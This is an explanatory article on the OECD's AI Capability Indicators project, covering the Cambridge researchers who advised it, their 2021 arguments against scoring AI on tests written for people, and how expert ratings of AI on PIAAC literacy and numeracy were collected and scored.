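# Cambridge researchers and the OECD's comparison of AI capabilities with human skills

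## What is the OECD project, and who from Cambridge worked on it?

The Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project compares what AI systems and robots can do with what people can do. It is a research programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers statistics and gives policy advice to its mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) launched the project in 2019. Its main product so far is a set of nine scales, the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in June 2025. A handful of researchers with posts at the University of Cambridge have advised the project, written for it or rated AI for it, though most of the experts who worked on the scales are based elsewhere.

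Children who start school now will look for their first jobs around 2040. To decide what they should learn, a ministry of education or labour would like to know which human abilities will still be hard for machines to reproduce by then, and what education would give most people some of those abilities. Révai, Staneva and Baret, writing for the OECD, ask roughly these two questions in the opening chapter of the project's first volume. To answer them, a ministry needs a description of AI in the terms it already uses for people, such as reading or solving problems.

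Economists had approached this by studying jobs. In the best-known attempt, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, working from a US database of job descriptions, and then used a statistical model to extend the labels to about 700. Révai and colleagues object that the database describes each task in a single line, which is too little to show how hard the task is. Judging a whole job also mixes tasks that a machine can do with tasks that it can't, and requires knowledge of both AI and job design, which they argue no expert has. They propose setting jobs aside at first and measuring AI one ability at a time. They want the measures to be valid (they capture what AI can do), reliable (other experts following the same procedure would get much the same answer) and meaningful (an official who knows nothing about AI can see what follows from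 them). Much AI testing already aims to be valid and reliable, and the reason for comparing AI with people is to make the results meaningful as well.

### Expert judgement and benchmarks

Broadly, researchers can find out what AI can do either by asking experts or by giving a system a test and counting the right answers.

The first is expert judgement, in which specialists rate AI from their own knowledge, without running anything. The project began by having computer scientists read questions from tests written for people and judge whether current technology could answer them. This method works for systems the raters have no access to, and it can cover abilities for which nobody has built a test. But the ratings can only be as good as the raters' knowledge, which goes out of date in a fast-moving field, and two competent people may disagree about the same question.

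A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers or outside testers use to score AI systems. Anyone with access to a system can repeat the test, which is an advantage over asking for opinions, but it is less clear what the score means. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. One can't tell from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem in the set, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and the average is a poor guide to other mathematics tests. A ministry has a harder task, because it has to judge from the competition score how the model would do in a classroom or an office. According to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the chapter on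 method in the OECD's June 2025 report, benchmark results mean little to people outside AI, and even researchers don't know how the results relate to work in real situations.

The OECD could contribute to this comparison because it runs two of the world's largest tests of human skills. The Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after its parent programme, tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. PISA tests 15-year-old students in reading, mathematics and science. Both have long been run in many countries, so the OECD knows how skills vary across whole populations. PIAAC also collects information about people's work.

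Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this lets analysts estimate which workers AI might affect. PIAAC sorts its questions into levels by how difficult adults find them. If experts judge that AI can handle questions up to a certain level, an analyst can divide the workforce into people who don't use the skill daily, people who use it daily and are more proficient than AI, and people who use it daily and are not more proficient. Révai and colleagues expect automation to affect mainly the last group, though the forecast may not hold, since employers have to adopt the technology first.

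A test written for people can be used with either method. Experts can rate AI on its questions, or someone can give the questions to a chatbot, which makes the test a benchmark with a human baseline (human performance to compare with the machine's). The project has published both kinds of work, including a short OECD paper from July 2023 that compared GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, with 15-year-olds on PISA.

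The 2025 indicators also rest on more than opinion. The OECD writes that, ideally, formal tests with comparable results for humans and AI would support every scale. For many abilities no such tests exist, so experts weigh the available evidence, including benchmark scores and competitions, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. The contrast between expert judgement and benchmarks is therefore partly a matter of how much of the final rating someone could check by running a test.

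### From the 2016 pilot to the 2026 exposure measure

The project grew out of a 2016 pilot, in which CERI asked a group of computer scientists to rate how well the technology of the time could answer each question in PIAAC. Some of them also predicted how well AI would do ten years later. Stuart Elliott, who now leads the AIFS project, published the results in October 2017. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, summarised them in his foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), writing that AI already outperformed most people on basic information-processing tasks. That is a strong claim, since computer scientists had judged that AI could pass the test but no AI system had taken it.

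The pilot also exposed a problem with the questions themselves, which can measure different skills in people and computers. One kind of question asks the test-taker to count the objects in a picture. This tests simple numeracy in an adult, but for a computer the counting is trivial and the hard part is seeing the objects. Another worry was that engineers can often train a system to handle one specific task while it still fails on others much like it. A person who answers a question correctly probably has the underlying skill, but that inference is much less reliable for a machine.

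When the main project began in 2019, it needed people who had thought about what a test measures when the test-taker isn't human. It held an online meeting of psychologists and computer scientists on 5 and 6 October 2020. Their papers became Volume 1, which Schleicher presented as the first steps towards a "PISA for AI". Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supported the work with a grant.

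The plan in that volume was to try out different kinds of test in 2021, assess AI across the full range of abilities in 2022 and 2023, and analyse what the results meant for work and education in 2024. The work took longer than planned. In 2023 the OECD published a new study in which 15 experts rated AI on PIAAC again. Volume 2 came out the same year, and the OECD thanks 64 experts for taking part in its assessments or giving advice. By then the project was moving from rating AI on existing human tests to writing new scales, which run from problems AI has solved (level 1) to every aspect of a human ability (level 5). The project sent these scales out for peer review in late 2024 and finalised the ratings of AI that November.

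The OECD released the nine indicators on 3 June 2025 in beta form, expecting to revise them. A technical report describes the method behind each scale and includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that the OECD left out of the release. The technical report's date is slightly uncertain. The June report describes it as a companion published at the same time, but the technical report's abstract refers to the June release as a past event, and it may well be the 243-page publication that the project page lists under 14 November 2025.

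The latest step is the AI Exposure Measure of May 2026. It uses an AI Capability Gap Index, which measures the gap between what an occupation requires and the level AI has reached on the nine scales. A small gap means the occupation is more exposed. The OECD does not offer the measure as a prediction of job losses, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page still includes the project's two original questions in almost the same words.

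### The people from Cambridge

Cambridge researchers took part mainly through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a university research centre that studies AI and its consequences. The table gives each person's affiliation at the time of the work, as far as it is known.

| Person | Affiliation at the time | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València on his 2021 chapter; both CFI and València by 2025 | Adviser and chapter author for Volume 1; rater in the 2023 PIAAC study; one of the experts thanked in Volume 2; co-author of the 2025 scale for metacognition and critical thinking |
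| Lucy Cheke | CFI in 2021; CFI and Cambridge's Department of Psychology by 2025 | Adviser and chapter author for Volume 1; took part in discussions for the 2023 PIAAC study; reviewer or adviser for the 2025 indicators |
| Marta Halina | CFI | Co-author of Cheke's chapter in Volume 1 |
| Matthew Crosby | CFI | Co-author of Cheke's chapter in Volume 1 |
| Marko Tešić | Probably CFI; the OECD gives no affiliation | Reviewer or adviser for the 2025 indicators |

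Hernández-Orallo did the most of the five, but his affiliation is the hardest to establish. He is a computer scientist who has spent much of his career studying how to measure intelligence in machines, animals and people. He listed only València as his affiliation on his 2021 chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. In June of that year, however, he listed both València and CFI on *What and How to Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2021), his slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST. His website now describes him as Director of Research at CFI and a research professor at Cambridge, on partial leave from València. Calling the 2021 chapter Cambridge work would therefore be a stretch, although he had ties to Cambridge that year.

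The same goes for the 2025 scale for metacognition, the capacity to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning. His co-author, Kexin-Jiang Chen, was not at Cambridge; Zhou and colleagues list Chen's only affiliation as the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The project also asked a group for a framework to sort the instruments used to evaluate AI, which the group presented in *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022). Three of the group's six members were at València and none gave a Cambridge address. València therefore has at least as good a claim as Cambridge to credit for Hernández-Orallo's part in the project.

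Cambridge's share of the project was small by headcount. Of the 18 chapters that outside experts wrote for Volume 1, one came from Cambridge, the chapter on common sense by Cheke, Halina and Crosby. For the 2025 indicators, the OECD names 33 people who developed the scales, including Hernández-Orallo, and another 33 who reviewed them or gave advice, including Cheke and Tešić. The OECD's totals vary a little. In one place it counts a core group of 30 and 25 reviewers, in another 32 authors and 25 reviewers, and in its summary more than 50 experts. Elliott and his team at the OECD planned the work and produced the reports. The lists don't give affiliations, so they could include others with Cambridge posts, most likely among the 64 people in Volume 2, but probably too few to make the share large.

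In 2021, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo were two of the project's five advisers, called "Critical Friends", whom the OECD describes as a crucial sounding board throughout the work on the meeting and the first volume. Both were still involved in the 2023 PIAAC study, where the OECD lists Hernández-Orallo among the raters and thanks Cheke for her part in the discussions. Because they were present while the method was taking shape, they may have had more influence than their number suggests, though it is hard to tell from the acknowledgements how much of the final design came from them.

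Cambridge has a second centre with an interest in advanced AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Like CFI, it belongs to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER has no visible part in the OECD project, since none of the five gives it as an affiliation on this work. Three chapter authors give CFI as their address, but the OECD's acknowledgements don't thank it as an institution, and the OECD publishes the results under its own name. The Cambridge contribution therefore seems best described as the work of individuals. Hernández-Orallo's website is consistent with this, as it lists the 2021 chapter and his talk at the expert meeting among his own publications and presentations.

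Some of the people who helped the OECD with scales that lean on expert judgement have also been building an alternative that relies on running tests. Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and a third Critical Friend, Patrick Kyllonen of the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, co-wrote *General Scales* with Zhou, Chen and others. They rate how much of each ability every test question demands, then derive a system's abilities from its results on thousands of these questions.

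## What did Cambridge researchers advise in 2021 about testing AI against people?

Hernández-Orallo's chapter in Volume 1 already contained much of the reasoning behind that alternative. Roughly, he advised the OECD to measure abilities, stop giving machines tests written for people, and build new tests on a scale that doesn't depend on who takes them. The chapter from CFI, by Cheke, Halina and Crosby, has a narrower subject, the "common sense" that every employer assumes in a new recruit and that hardly any test for adults measures. Both chapters were written when the language model under discussion was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and some of their claims about AI are now outdated.

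### Abilities instead of tasks

Hernández-Orallo argues that AI's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at the next. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AI needed almost another 20 years to reach the top level at Go, a seemingly similar challenge, and the program that did it worked completely differently. His other example is housework, where robots had cleaned floors for years but none could properly clean a table full of objects.

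He would rather rate abilities, as psychologists do with people. He uses "skill" to mean something learned, such as programming in Python or playing the guitar, and "ability" to mean the more lasting capacity to acquire skills. He also had an economic reason. Work tasks change quickly, partly because of AI, and a machine that engineers must rebuild for each new task will often cost more than a worker. He therefore expected the profitable systems to be those with general abilities, which could learn new skills by themselves.

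Choosing which abilities to rate is harder. Psychologists derive many of their lists from test scores. If people who do well on one kind of question also tend to do well on another, a common ability probably lies behind both. But this method can group two quite different capacities together just because they occur together in humans. The subfields of AI are no better as a guide, since they follow current techniques. With the philosopher Karina Vold, Hernández-Orallo had therefore merged lists from human psychology, animal research and AI, and reduced them to 14 abilities. Their main rule was to keep two abilities separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. They left out processing speed, which appears in human taxonomies, because it isn't an ability in this sense.

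The table pairs each of the 14 with the closest of the nine indicators the OECD published in 2025. The matches are approximate because the two lists use different categories.

| Ability in the 2021 chapter | What it covers | Nearest 2025 indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Memory processes | Storing information and recovering it at will | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions or demonstrations | Knowledge, learning and memory |
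| Visual processing | Recognising objects, symbols and movement | Vision |
| Auditory processing | Making out speech and music, even in noise | None; speech is part of Language |
| Attention and search | Picking out what matters and ignoring the rest | None; partly Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving things and handling them | Manipulation |
| Navigation | Moving safely between places | Part of Robotic intelligence |
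| Planning and acting | Foreseeing consequences and choosing a course of action | Problem solving; Robotic intelligence |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing new conclusions from numbers or logic | Problem solving |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding and producing language and other meaningful material | Language |
| Communication | Exchanging information with others to some effect | Language; Social interaction |
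| Emotion and self-control | Understanding emotions and controlling one's own | Part of Social interaction |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend | Social interaction |
| Metacognition | Judging one's own abilities and chances of success | Metacognition and critical thinking |

The OECD's list covers most of the 14 abilities and adds creativity. But the OECD did not follow the rule for keeping abilities apart. Under that rule, memory and learning need separate scales, because a database can store and retrieve facts perfectly without being able to generalise from any of them. The OECD puts both on one scale, with retrieving structured records at level 1 and learning through interaction with the world at level 4.

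Merging abilities makes the list shorter and easier for officials to use, but it hides differences between systems. For example, the OECD places both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 on the social interaction scale. ChatGPT has a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems.

### Six objections to giving machines human tests

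Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons not to give machines tests designed for people, even though psychologists have developed and checked those tests over many decades. Two American computer scientists who also wrote for the volume provide some of the clearest examples: Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, and Kenneth Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*.

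1. A test works only for the population it was designed for. A program might correctly answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, Davis notes, and be at a loss when someone asks whether you can fold a watermelon. No examiner would bother to ask a pupil about the watermelon.
2. People are agents with bodies, while a lot of AI is a component of something else. A phone app plots a route, but its owner does the walking and decides where to go, so it isn't clear whether to test the app or the two together. Hernández-Orallo thinks people should in general be free to use their AI tools in tests, as many maths exams already allow calculators.
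3. One person can do well on many tests, but when people say that AI has solved two problems they often mean two different systems. The programs that did best on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were not the ones that competed in RoboCup, a robot football tournament.
4. Developers can build a system for the test. Whenever AI researchers got hold of a type of IQ question, they needed less and less time, though more and more computing power, to produce a program that excelled at it. The program could do nothing else.
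5. AI is also developing abilities that human tests leave out. In its summary of the volume, the OECD mentions generating realistic images.
6. People and machines use very different resources. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, learned from so many games that a person would need about 6,800 years to get the same exposure, according to Forbus. Developers may also leave out of the account the people who labelled the training data.

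The fourth objection probably weakens test scores the most, because a system can end up fitted to a test without anyone meaning to cheat. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs that researchers used to test whether a program could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had given online workers the first sentence of each pair and asked them to write the second. The workers fell into habits, such as adding a "not" when they needed a contradiction, so a program could classify the pairs fairly well without looking at the first sentence. Since the training and test examples came from the same collection, the shortcut couldn't be detected from the test score.

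This is a case of overfitting, in which a system does well on examples like those in its training and badly on others. Hernández-Orallo compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve problems but was picking up cues from the people around it. Researchers usually responded by replacing the benchmark. They had designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, to require common sense. When programs found statistical tricks for answering the questions, researchers replaced the challenge with a much larger version, Winogrande, and new language models soon did well on that too. Hernández-Orallo concluded that people were hugely overestimating AI's results on human tests.

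He grants that people also train for tests, though he thinks they do it less. He also concedes that if a system fails only on questions that people fail too, it may really be better than people. His objection puts the burden on testers to keep looking for questions that are easy for people and hard for the machine. If they stop finding any, the high score starts to be good evidence of the system's ability.

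### Scores without a common unit

Even with good benchmarks for every ability, the results would be hard to combine. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of 90% on ImageNet, 72% on Winogrande and 570 points in the video game Pac-Man. These scores can't sensibly be averaged because they have no common unit, even though two of them are percentages. The 90% means nine in ten of ImageNet's particular photographs, and the same program would have scored lower if the people who compiled them had included more blurred ones. There is no basis for treating a percentage point on ImageNet as equal to one on Winogrande, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to.

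The obvious remedy is to compare each score with people's scores. AI researchers often call any score above the human average "human-level", which he considers misleading. He prefers percentiles, which give the share of people whom the machine beats, but these can also mislead because they depend on how much people differ. Suppose nearly all adults recognise between 97% and 99% of household objects. A machine that recognises 96% would rank below almost everyone, even though it recognises almost as many objects as they do. In mental arithmetic, where people differ widely, a machine could be much further behind the best performers and still rank respectably.

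He therefore recommends that new tests use an intrinsic scale, which is independent of the population tested. Height in centimetres is intrinsic, whereas "taller than 80% of adults" depends on which adults are measured. An intrinsic scale for an ability would order tasks by their inherent difficulty, and testers could then measure how far up the scale people and machines get. The 2021 chapter has no instructions for building such a scale, which is a serious gap in the advice, though the demand ratings in *General Scales* are a later attempt to fill it.

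This recommendation is awkward for the OECD. PIAAC's levels are useful to a ministry because they come from a population. A ministry could learn nothing about its workforce from a new intrinsic scale until someone had tested people on it, at considerable cost. On the other hand, Hernández-Orallo expects people's abilities to shift as they come to rely on AI. He says factual memory is already declining because anyone can look things up. If he is right, the meaning of a scale tied to today's adults will slowly change.

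None of the tests Hernández-Orallo wanted existed in 2021, and the OECD needed something sooner. He suggested expert judgement, collected through rubrics or questionnaires, as a practical alternative. He also described a halfway method he had worked on with Fernando Martínez-Plumed and others, in which experts link benchmarks to the 14 abilities, and the abilities to tasks in different occupations. Because benchmark scores can't be added up, the method counts the research papers or media articles about each benchmark. This measures how much attention an ability is getting, not how good AI is at it. The OECD mostly used expert judgement, and its raters for the 2023 PIAAC study included Hernández-Orallo, Davis and Forbus, despite their doubts about human tests.

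### Common sense at work

Cheke and colleagues use "common sense" for abilities that people share with many animals and that AI at the time mostly lacked. For example, the grandmasters at a world chess championship can also make a coffee, find the bathroom and work the lights in their hotel rooms. The paper divides the physical abilities into three groups. Spatial memory includes keeping track of one's own movements, forming a mental map and remembering where one left something. Object representation means seeing things as objects that have uses and still exist when out of sight. Psychologists call this last part object permanence, and children start to search for hidden objects at around 12 months. Causal reasoning includes working out that a large object must be in the larger of two boxes, or that a ball will roll down a slope.

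The researchers use examples to show that ordinary jobs depend on even these basic skills. Amazon's warehouse robots carried whole racks along fixed paths, while people still picked and packed the products. To find a particular parcel, a robot would have to recognise it as an object, work out from its shape and weight how to hold it, and infer that the barcode might be underneath. A robot carer would need to look for a hearing aid that had dropped out of sight and choose a flat surface for a cup of tea. Even office software has objects that move, overlap and hide one another. The researchers argue that an agent that can use PowerPoint needs a kind of intuitive physics of software to learn Google Slides without retraining.

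Other people are harder still, because their behaviour is ambiguous. Someone's gaze gives a direction, but an observer has to infer from context what the person is looking at. An office assistant should process papers that a colleague puts on the desk and ignore papers that fall there from a shelf. A carer has to distinguish a patient who lies down from one who falls down. Cheke and colleagues separate several abilities that an observer might use in such cases: predicting behaviour from visible cues, inferring a goal, or using a full theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to others. The distinction matters for testing because a system could pass many social tests by reading cues alone.

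Tests for adults leave out these basic skills because, as the OECD explains, healthy adults hardly differ in them, and a question that everyone answers correctly can't help an employer choose between candidates. A machine can therefore do well on an adult test and still lack these skills. Psychologists do have tests of such skills for animals and young children, who may lack them, but these tests don't transfer directly to AI. Many children's tests are meant to diagnose a problem rather than grade an ability, and other tests rely on the habits of a particular species.

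Crosby and Halina had already helped adapt some of them. Their Animal-AI Testbed is a simulated arena with realistic physics, in which an artificial agent looks for rewards and avoids penalties. During training it can explore the arena and learn how walls, ramps and other objects behave, much as a laboratory animal gets used to its surroundings. It then faces 300 tasks that it hasn't trained on. Some are mazes, from simple Y-shapes to ones with many arms. In others the reward moves out of sight, or the agent can reach it only with a tool. The agent passes a task if it collects enough reward within the time limit.

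According to Cheke and colleagues, the best agents of the time could keep track of their own movements and showed the beginnings of mental maps and of inference about objects. They said object permanence, memory for events and intuitive physics needed further research. These results were better evidence than an opinion poll of experts, because the agents had taken the tests. But the agents were all trained in one simulated world, and the testbed had no tasks for social common sense, which Cheke and colleagues wanted to add. Hernández-Orallo liked the approach but warned that if such tests became common, developers might fit their systems to them too. He favoured keeping the tasks secret until training was over.

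### How the claims about AI have aged

The chapters were most wrong about specialisation. Cheke and colleagues wrote that AI systems cannot act outside the task they were trained for. Davis wrote that a program able to translate from English into French couldn't answer any questions in French, and that systems that really understand a text remained a distant goal. Today's chatbots translate, answer questions in French and write computer code in a single conversation. Whether they "understand" text is still debatable, but the practical limits Davis described are gone. He and Gary Marcus had once given GPT-3 the opening of a story about someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette, and it continued with the founding of a cremation association. Current models handle such a prompt easily. Davis also called the GPT series a step in the wrong direction, partly because it had no specified purpose,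 but that turned out to be a large part of its appeal.

The same change weakens Hernández-Orallo's objection that different systems solve different problems, since one model now takes hundreds of benchmarks. He had expected economic pressure to make AI less specialised. He wrote that the language models of 2021 answered more exam questions than the average person, but that small changes to a question could make them answer wrongly and that they did not really understand it. His point about small changes held up for some years. In ratings finalised in November 2024, the OECD still called language models brittle on problems stated in everyday language, though models have improved a great deal since then.

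Physical common sense lagged behind, as Cheke and colleagues had expected. They thought a robot would need it to dress or wash a patient without risking injury. On the OECD's manipulation scale, helping to dress a person is a typical level 5 task, and the best robots of late 2024 were at level 2. The same OECD report describes progress in mathematics but continuing trouble in reasoning about objects in space, which fits Forbus's prediction that AI would take over more professional reasoning before it mastered common sense.

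The evidence on social common sense is thinner. The OECD states flatly that AI lacks theory of mind, but also says that few benchmarks address the full complexity of social interaction. The claim therefore rests largely on the judgement of the experts who wrote that scale, and does little to independently confirm the 2021 warning.

The warnings about measurement have held up best, perhaps because they don't depend on AI being weak. Two benchmarks still have no common unit, however strong the system being tested. With a stronger system, it is also harder to tell whether a high score comes from the ability or from a shortcut, because the easy ways of exposing a shortcut stop working. Davis also pointed out that rare but catastrophic errors can escape a controlled test and appear only once many people use the system. This applies at least as much to a product with a billion users as it did to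 GPT-3.

### What the OECD did with the advice

Not everyone in the volume agreed that tests should measure abilities. Davis thought the most reliable tests would check a well-defined task in a particular workplace, such as detecting one type of condition in medical images, and would include flawed images and unusual patients. For anything broader, he advised testers to look for strengths and weaknesses instead of giving a mark out of 100. He also doubted that measuring abilities is a good way to learn about jobs. Word processors largely replaced typists, even though they couldn't feed paper into a typewriter or give a frank opinion of a letter.

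Forbus took a middle position. He wanted psychologists and AI researchers to design a battery of tests together, covering learning, knowledge, reasoning and the ability to manage one's own affairs over long periods. He thought more task-based measures would also be necessary.

Which side is right depends on the question. A hospital buying a program to read scans should follow Davis. His method is less helpful to a ministry planning school curricula for 2040, because it can't test tasks that don't exist yet. But his point about typists is a problem for the ministry too, since even a perfect measure of abilities would not have predicted what happened to them.

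In the volume's closing chapter, *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Stuart Elliott writes that his team had hoped to find one comprehensive taxonomy with tests to match. The contributors persuaded him to combine approaches, because it is hard to tell which ability a system lacks when it fails a whole task, and tests of separate abilities don't show whether those abilities work together. He wanted both kinds of test, along with a special group of tests for the "missing" capabilities that AI lacked and most human tests ignored, and he connected the CFI chapter with this group.

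By 2025 the OECD had chosen to assess AI by abilities rather than work tasks. Its main argument was that a modern economy has thousands of work tasks but only a small number of basic capabilities, which are easier to explain to officials. It also now saw human tests such as PIAAC mainly as inspiration for new AI tests. Both positions are close to what Hernández-Orallo had recommended, though several other contributors had also warned against relying on human tests. The clearest sign of his influence is the metacognition scale, which he co-wrote and which describes levels of task demand without referring to people or AI.

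The other scales mostly lack an intrinsic measure, and the OECD admits that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, the kind of inconsistency that an intrinsic scale was meant to prevent. Common sense has no indicator of its own but is included at the higher levels of problem solving and robotic intelligence. The OECD's published summary of the evidence for the nine scales doesn't mention Animal-AI or any other test from animal psychology. In 2021 Forbus also stressed how hard it is to turn an everyday situation into a well-defined professional problem, as a doctor does with a patient's complaint. This did become one of the main dimensions of the problem-solving scale that he wrote with Kyllonen.

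Expert judgement still takes the place of missing tests. The OECD planned to hold a first workshop on new tests in 2026 and to begin developing them in 2027, six years after Hernández-Orallo suggested expert ratings as an interim measure.

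## How did experts rate AI on tests written for people, and how far can the ratings be trusted?

The OECD ran five rating exercises between 2016 and 2022: two on PIAAC, one on science questions from PISA and two on tasks from occupational exams. Experts read tasks written for people and estimated whether AI at the time could do them. They broadly agreed about reading but split into two camps on numeracy, where AI seemed to have got better or worse since 2016 depending on whose ratings were counted.

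### What a rater does

In the 2021 repeat of the PIAAC pilot, reported in the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), eleven computer scientists received the test a week before an online survey opened, and then had two weeks to complete the survey. They rated AI on 113 questions, 57 on literacy and 56 on numeracy. A literacy question might require finding a piece of information in a job advertisement or on a web page. Numeracy questions often include a table, a graph or a picture.

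For every question, raters stated how confident they were that AI technology could carry out the task. They could choose 0% (a firm no), 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75% or 100% (a firm yes), or say that they didn't know. Each percentage therefore combined what the rater thought AI could do with how sure the rater was. Raters could also explain each answer, and they predicted how AI would do on the same question in 2026.

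Nobody had built a system to take PIAAC, so the raters had to imagine one. It could use only techniques already described in the literature, and a team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt them to the test. The raters were to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions, an instruction that later caused most of the trouble.

Ten days after the survey, the raters met online for four hours. Each had a sheet with their own ratings next to the group's averages, and they discussed the questions that had divided them most. The OECD had adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see how the group answered, and answer again until they converge. Separate answers make it harder for a forceful member to sway the others, and the feedback lets people learn from colleagues who know more. The OECD added open discussion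 because no one can keep track of every AI system. After the meeting the raters could reopen the survey and change their answers, but none of the 11 did, so the published figures are their opinions from before the discussion.

### How ratings become a score

In an invented example, 11 raters consider a question about a bus timetable. Six choose 75%, four choose 0% and one chooses 50%. Under the majority rule that the OECD applied in 2021, ratings of 75% and 100% count as yes, 0% and 25% count as no, and "Maybe" (50%) and "Don't know" are excluded. The vote is six to four, so AI gets full credit for the question. But the average of the 11 ratings is 45%, which suggests that AI is more likely to fail than succeed.

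If one of the six lowers their rating to 25%, the vote is tied and the question is left out of the calculation. If a second does the same, AI fails the question, even though the average rating has fallen by only nine points, to 36%.

AI's score on the whole test is the share of questions it passes, leaving out those on which the experts reached no majority. The OECD prefers this to an average rating because it can be compared with a person's percentage of correct answers. An average measures confidence, and 50% could mean that every expert is unsure or that half are certain AI would succeed and half are certain it would fail. But the majority rule ignores the minority, however large, and a single vote can decide a question. The OECD also tried giving less weight to hesitant answers and counting "Maybe" as half a yes. The overall scores changed only a little, ranging from 80% to 83% in literacy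 and from 66% to 73% in numeracy.

### Literacy and numeracy, 2016 and 2021

In the 2016 pilot, 11 computer scientists rated the questions at a two-day meeting, where they could answer only "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Some used "Maybe" when they didn't know and others when they meant a hesitant yes, so the later survey had a finer scale. Elliott's original report on the pilot used averages, and the OECD recalculated the results with the majority rule to compare the two years.

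Six of the 11 experts took part again in 2021, joined by five newcomers, including Hernández-Orallo, whom the OECD lists under his València post. The numeracy ratings diverged so much that the OECD asked four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate that half of the test in September 2022, bringing the number of numeracy raters to 15. The table shows the share of questions that most raters thought AI could answer, with the average adult's literacy results for comparison.

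| Difficulty of the questions | AI, literacy, 2016 | AI, literacy, 2021 | Average adult, literacy | AI, numeracy, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% | 66% |

PIAAC puts people and questions on the same scale. An adult at a given level correctly answers about two-thirds of the questions at that level, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. Someone in the middle of Level 2 gets 92% of Level 1 questions right but only 26% of Level 3 questions. AI's literacy score of 80% is between those of Level 3 adults (67%) and Level 4 adults (86%). Only 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries score above Level 3. The OECD concluded that 59% of the workforce used literacy every day at work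 and were no better at it than AI.

In numeracy, AI's 66% lies between the scores of Level 2 adults (52%) and Level 3 adults (74%), and the OECD put the corresponding share of the workforce at between 27% and 44%. But the raters expected AI, unlike a person, to do worse on the easiest questions than on those at Level 2, probably in part because some easy questions depend on recognising objects in a picture. Calling AI a "Level 2" performer is therefore misleading, since a Level 2 adult would get 89% of the easiest questions right.

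Some of these percentages are also based on very few questions. PIAAC has only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, and the raters reached a majority on five of them, so the 40% in the table is two questions out of five.

### Two camps on numeracy

In literacy, an average of 78% of the raters who gave a definite answer to a question gave the majority answer. On 48 of the 57 questions, at least two-thirds of them agreed. This is fairly good agreement, but it leaves out the fifth of all literacy answers that were "Maybe" or "Don't know".

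In numeracy the average majority was 62%, and two-thirds agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions. This agreement is weak, because roughly 13 experts gave a definite answer to each question, and 13 people tossing coins would have produced an average majority of about 61%.

Most of the raters were consistent from one question to the next, so they weren't guessing, but five thought AI could do almost none of the test and four thought it could do nearly all of it. Their discussion of a question about a salesperson's travel expenses shows why they disagreed. To answer it, the test-taker has to find the miles for the last trip in a logbook, multiply them by a rate and add a fixed daily amount. One group argued that developers could train an existing system on plenty of similar tables until it got such questions right. Others replied that this might work for one question, but that a single system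 for all the tables, maps, graphs and pictures in the test would take far more effort. They gave the question a low rating because they were thinking of the whole test. Both groups seem to have agreed that narrow solutions were feasible and that a system with general mathematical ability was not.

Hernández-Orallo was in the group of experts who rated AI low on numeracy, and his literacy ratings were among the two lowest. Low ratings would be expected from someone who had warned that a program can excel at one type of question and do nothing else, though he may have had other reasons.

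The clearest case is Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis who rated AI in both years. His answers implied that AI could do 70% of the numeracy test in 2016, but only 2% in 2021. He explained that in 2021 he had a much more general system in mind. His literacy ratings fell for the same reason, while those of the other five returning raters rose.

Such changes can affect the ratings more than any real progress in AI does. Based on the majority view of all participants, AI's numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD itself calls implausible. Among the six people who rated it both times, the score rose from 54% to 93% on Level 3 questions and from 20% to 60% on the hardest questions. So a ministry can't tell from the numeracy ratings even whether AI had improved.

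The rise in literacy ratings is much more credible. It appears in the full groups (55% to 80%) and among the six returning raters (48% to 85%), and it fits the arrival of large language models from 2018. The statistical support is modest. The OECD calls the increase in the full groups' average ratings significant at p = 0.08, which falls short of the customary 0.05, but a much stronger result was unlikely with only 11 raters a year.

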